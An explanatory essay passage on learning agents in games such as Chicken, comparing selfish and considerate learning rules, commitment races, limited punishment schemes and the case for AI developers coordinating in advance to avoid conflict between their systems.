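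The update rules show where the temptation comes from. When LOLA meets SOS, the total force settles at about 1.19. The SOS rider eases off whenever the total is above 1, while the LOLA rider keeps pushing harder, each by about 0.016 units per step. Every step therefore shifts about 0.03 points from one owner to the other. If the riders start out pushing equally hard, the owners' payoffs 100 steps later are roughly as follows:

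| Owner's choice | Other owner picks SOS | Other owner picks LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| SOS | 0 | −3 |
| LOLA | 3 | −0.4 |

Levi and colleagues let each owner choose an aim instead of a learning rule. The agent then commits to the strategy that best serves this aim, on the assumption that the other rider will respond selfishly. Forces had to lie between −2 and 3. Aiming for the lowest payoff and aiming for equality gave identical results:

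| Owner's chosen aim | Other agent aims for its own payoff | Other agent aims for the lowest payoff or equality |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −30 | −6.24 |
| Lowest payoff or equality | −11.24 | 0 |

Here the selfish aim is worse whatever the other owner does, so even a selfish owner should choose one of the other two.

The conclusions differ mainly because the considerate rider behaves differently in the two studies. In Hutter's experiment, the SOS rider keeps adjusting, so it retreats when LOLA pushes. In the calculation by Levi and colleagues, both riders choose only once. The selfish rider pushes with a force of 3 and expects the other to drop to −2, which would give it 5 points. The considerate rider stays at 0.5, and both lose points from the strain. If the considerate rider did drop to −2, it would get −5 instead of −11.24, but the selfish rider would then get the 5 points it expected.

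The penalty for mutual arrogance also differs. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, two LOLA riders lose only 0.4 points each, while two fully selfish leaders lose 30. If a considerate rider always retreated from a leader who pushed with a force of 3, the owners would be playing Chicken, where it is best to be selfish against a considerate rider and considerate against a selfish one. Neither table shows whether an owner gains from safety in general, because that depends on what the safe agent does when another agent pushes it and how much two arrogant agents lose when they meet.

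### When arrogance pays in Chicken

Suppose a company can give all its vehicles either an arrogant agent, which always drives straight, or a cautious one, which earns 0. In severe Chicken, an arrogant agent averages $1-101s$, where $s$ is the share of its encounters that are with copies (see the argument from adoption). The company therefore gains by choosing the arrogant agent only if copies account for fewer than 1 in 101 encounters.

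This result depends on several assumptions:

- Every opponent except a copy yields from the first encounter.
- Copies always crash and never learn to avoid each other.
- The owner pays for its own damage but faces no fines, lawsuits or lost customers.
- No other company fields an arrogant agent, so a cautious agent never has to yield to one.

The last assumption matters least. If arrogant agents are already on the road, a cautious agent loses a point whenever it meets one and averages $-s$. Being arrogant is then better as long as $1-101s>-s$, which moves the threshold slightly, to 1 in 100.

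So a large company has its own reason to be cautious. If a fifth of its vehicles' encounters are with one another, arrogance lowers its score by about 19 points per encounter. A small newcomer has the opposite incentive, because its vehicles rarely meet one another.

If many small owners keep switching to whichever agent earns more, the arrogant share should settle near 1 in 100. Two arrogant agents then meet in one encounter out of 10,000, which is the same crash rate as at the randomised equilibrium and far above the limit for the delivery vans. To meet that limit, the arrogant share would have to stay below about 1 in 6,000. At that level, an arrogant van still earns almost a full point more per encounter than a cautious one, so owners would keep switching to arrogant vans after their share had passed the safe level.

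### Choosing the settings

Owners who all use the same algorithm can still compete through its settings. Hutter let them choose the look-ahead rate for exact LOLA, in his milder version of Chicken, which pays 30 each when both drivers yield, and 40 and 0 when only one does. The table gives the average payoff of the owner in each row, in a single round played after 1,000 learning steps:

| Own look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
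|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Within the margin of error, a rate of 3 is the best choice against every opponent, so owners have no incentive to keep raising the rate. But two owners who both choose it average only about 21 each, far below the 30 they would get if both agents yielded. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a rate of 3 was also close to the best choice, and two such agents earned 29.8 of a possible 30 each. Self-interest can therefore lead owners to a good outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a mediocre one in this game. These payoffs cover only the final round, so an owner who also bore the losses from crashes during learning might choose differently.

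An owner can also mislead its own agent. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) examines users who report some of their parameters to software that then learns on their behalf. In three classes of games, including competition between firms over how much to produce, users generally had an incentive to misreport.

Chicken shows how this could undermine an approval. Suppose an owner tells a naive learner that it will lose half a point in a collision instead of 100. With those payoffs, driving straight is better whatever the other driver does, so the agent learns never to yield. An opponent given the true payoffs learns to yield, and the owner gains a point each time. If both owners do this, their vehicles collide and each loses 100. The approved learning rule never changes, so the approver has to control the payoffs owners can enter as well as the code.

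### Why an agent may need to be firm

An agent required to always give way, as a safeguard against arrogance, can be exploited. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) shows this with a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 0.5 if both yield and 0 if they crash. If only one yields, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. An owner who knows that the opponent will learn to yield can field an agent that always drives straight, earning 1 per round and leaving the opponent with 0.25. If they took turns yielding, each would average 0.625 per round.

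The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, makes a similar point in its essay *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. The essay argues that systems that accept any proposed agreement would avoid bargaining failures, but others could exploit them so easily that developers would probably refuse to field them.

The tournament by Lee and colleagues provides some evidence for this view if we treat its results for mild Chicken as payoffs to owners. Against a naive learner, SHAPER earned the most, 3.92 per round, by driving straight. Against SHAPER, the naive learner earned the most of the other entrants, 0.98, by yielding. But against DUOS, another DUOS earned the most, 2.92, while SHAPER earned only 0.27. Among these seven entrants, DUOS paired with itself is therefore a learning equilibrium, in which neither owner gains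 by switching algorithms alone.

DUOS achieves this by not yielding to SHAPER, which is also why the two crash in more than 90 percent of rounds. The version of DUOS trained on Chicken does yield to M-FOS, another agent that drives straight. The rise in M-FOS's average score implies that it earned about 3.85 per round against this version, compared with 2.90 for a copy. Unlike the more dangerous version, the safer one therefore gives other owners a reason to field an aggressive agent.

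### How much firmness is enough

An agent can deter a bully without fighting every time. In severe Chicken, suppose that it drives straight with probability $r$ when it meets an opponent that never yields. The bully's average payoff is then

$$(1-r)\cdot 1+r\cdot(-100)=1-101r.$$

If the bully's owner could instead get 0 by fielding an agent that also yields, a refusal rate of 1 in 101 removes the gain from bullying.

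The welfare-based agents of Levi and colleagues happen to behave almost exactly this way, because they drive straight 1 percent of the time. A bully that meets one averages −0.01, no more than a second welfare-based agent would. The agent's owner loses about a point per meeting with a bully, since the agent averages −1.99 instead of the −1 it would get by always yielding.

The threat works only if the bully's owner knows about it and responds. A bully already on the road will crash into the firm agent once in 101 meetings. These crashes alone would exceed the vans' limit of one collision in 36.5 million meetings if more than about one opponent in 360,000 were a bully. If bullies are common, an agent firm enough to deter them can't meet the limit.

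The worst case is when both sides are firm. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describes commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. He points out that transparency has mixed effects. A driver who can watch the other closely may notice a commitment in time to avoid making one too. But throwing out the wheel is useful only if the other driver sees it, so transparency also makes doing so more tempting.

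### Limited punishment

DiGiovanni and Tewari propose an algorithm, LAFF, that adapts to its opponent but stops adapting when that would reward exploitation. It contains several smaller algorithms, each suited to a different kind of opponent. LAFF starts with the one that would earn the most against the kind of opponent it suits, and moves to the next if its earnings fall too far short of that amount. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to a strategy that offers a fair division and punishes deviations from it.

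As in Foolproof Cooperative Learning, the punishment has to last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but DiGiovanni and Tewari also require a small safety margin. In severe Chicken, if the plan is for both drivers to yield, one round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so two are needed. If the plan is to take turns, deviating leaves the driver worse off even before any punishment, because a driver who goes straight out of turn crashes and one who gives up its turn loses a point.

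DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's average regret against each of its target classes approaches zero, while an exploiter's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An owner who understands this has no reason to field an exploiter. But the proof assumes that both players know all the payoffs and share a source of randomness. LAFF also has the same drawback as Manipulator in Chicken, because every round it spends punishing a bully that won't yield is a crash, and regret doesn't measure the harm to people near the road.

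In larger games, such guarantees may also require too much computation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that an efficient algorithm with a universal guarantee against manipulation could be used to approximate Nash equilibria efficiently in two-player games. That problem is PPAD-complete and therefore probably intractable.

A less destructive option is to settle disputes by lot. Clifton gives an example from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each. The first would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting costs each side $c$. If they trust a simulator that reproduces these odds, they can let it decide who gets the territory:

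| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| War | $pd-c$ | $(1-p)d-c$ |
| Simulated war | $pd$ | $(1-p)d$ |

Each side keeps its chance of winning and saves the cost of fighting.

Two vans could similarly let a trusted random draw decide who goes first. If the loser expects the winner to drive straight, it has no reason to ignore the result, because yielding takes one point off its score and a collision takes off 100. Each van still has an even chance of going first. Both vans must recognise the same draw, which their developers have to arrange beforehand.

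### The case for coordination among developers

Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers should make such arrangements in advance because even highly capable agents may fail to do so later. The essay is about AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which might bargain over territory or weapons instead of a narrow street. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A bargaining problem can have several reasonable solutions that the parties rank differently. Intelligence alone does not tell them which one to choose.
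2. Agents can also start from different beliefs, so one may consider its threat credible while the other thinks it is bluffing.
3. Systems trained separately are more likely to differ in these ways, because training rewards each for getting along with the partners it meets there.
4. If the agents try to choose a procedure for resolving the difference, each procedure favours one of them, so they face another bargaining problem.
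5. Today's developers know less about which arrangement would favour them, but they know that all of them would lose from a conflict. They should therefore find it easier to agree.

The essay supports the third step with evidence about people. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, Western students' average offers were typically 42 to 48 percent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the average ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Experiments that pair people from different cultures mostly find less cooperation than experiments within one culture, but the essay treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it. LOLA agents from separate training runs chose different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky, which is closer to the case in question, though the game is tiny.

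One objection is that capable agents would find the bargain themselves, since they also lose from conflict and might reason their way to a procedure that both consider fair. People with trustworthy AI assistants would also be better placed than today's developers to design cooperative systems. In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that very intelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate. But it argues that developers may lose control of early systems before those systems can help, that competition may leave little time to solve the problem, and that early systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors.

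The objection is strong when agents can talk, have time and haven't yet committed themselves. People often agree to toss a coin without first arguing about who benefits from coin tosses, so the fourth step doesn't show that such agents will fail. It shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee success. The reply about time applies directly to two vans that have seconds to decide. Coordinating in advance is also an easy precaution if developers only need to agree on a shared signal or rule.

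Developers could go further by agreeing on a welfare function and on the algorithms that will pursue it, then punishing anyone who deploys something else. The Center's overview describes a working paper that explores this approach, although its co-author doubts the paper's algorithm has much practical use. Another possibility in the essay is to require each new system to pass tests against those already in use, so that later developers adapt to earlier ones. This could encourage developers to race to release first and set the terms.

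How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on the owners' game. According to the essay, agreements on compatible systems are likely to be largely self-enforcing, because a developer who deviates from a shared convention also harms itself. For example, if the convention is that the van travelling uphill goes first, a van that ignores it risks a collision. But in Hutter's Tandem experiment, an owner who promised to use SOS would gain at the other's expense by secretly switching to LOLA. Enforcing that promise requires inspections of the deployed algorithm and penalties larger than the gain from cheating.
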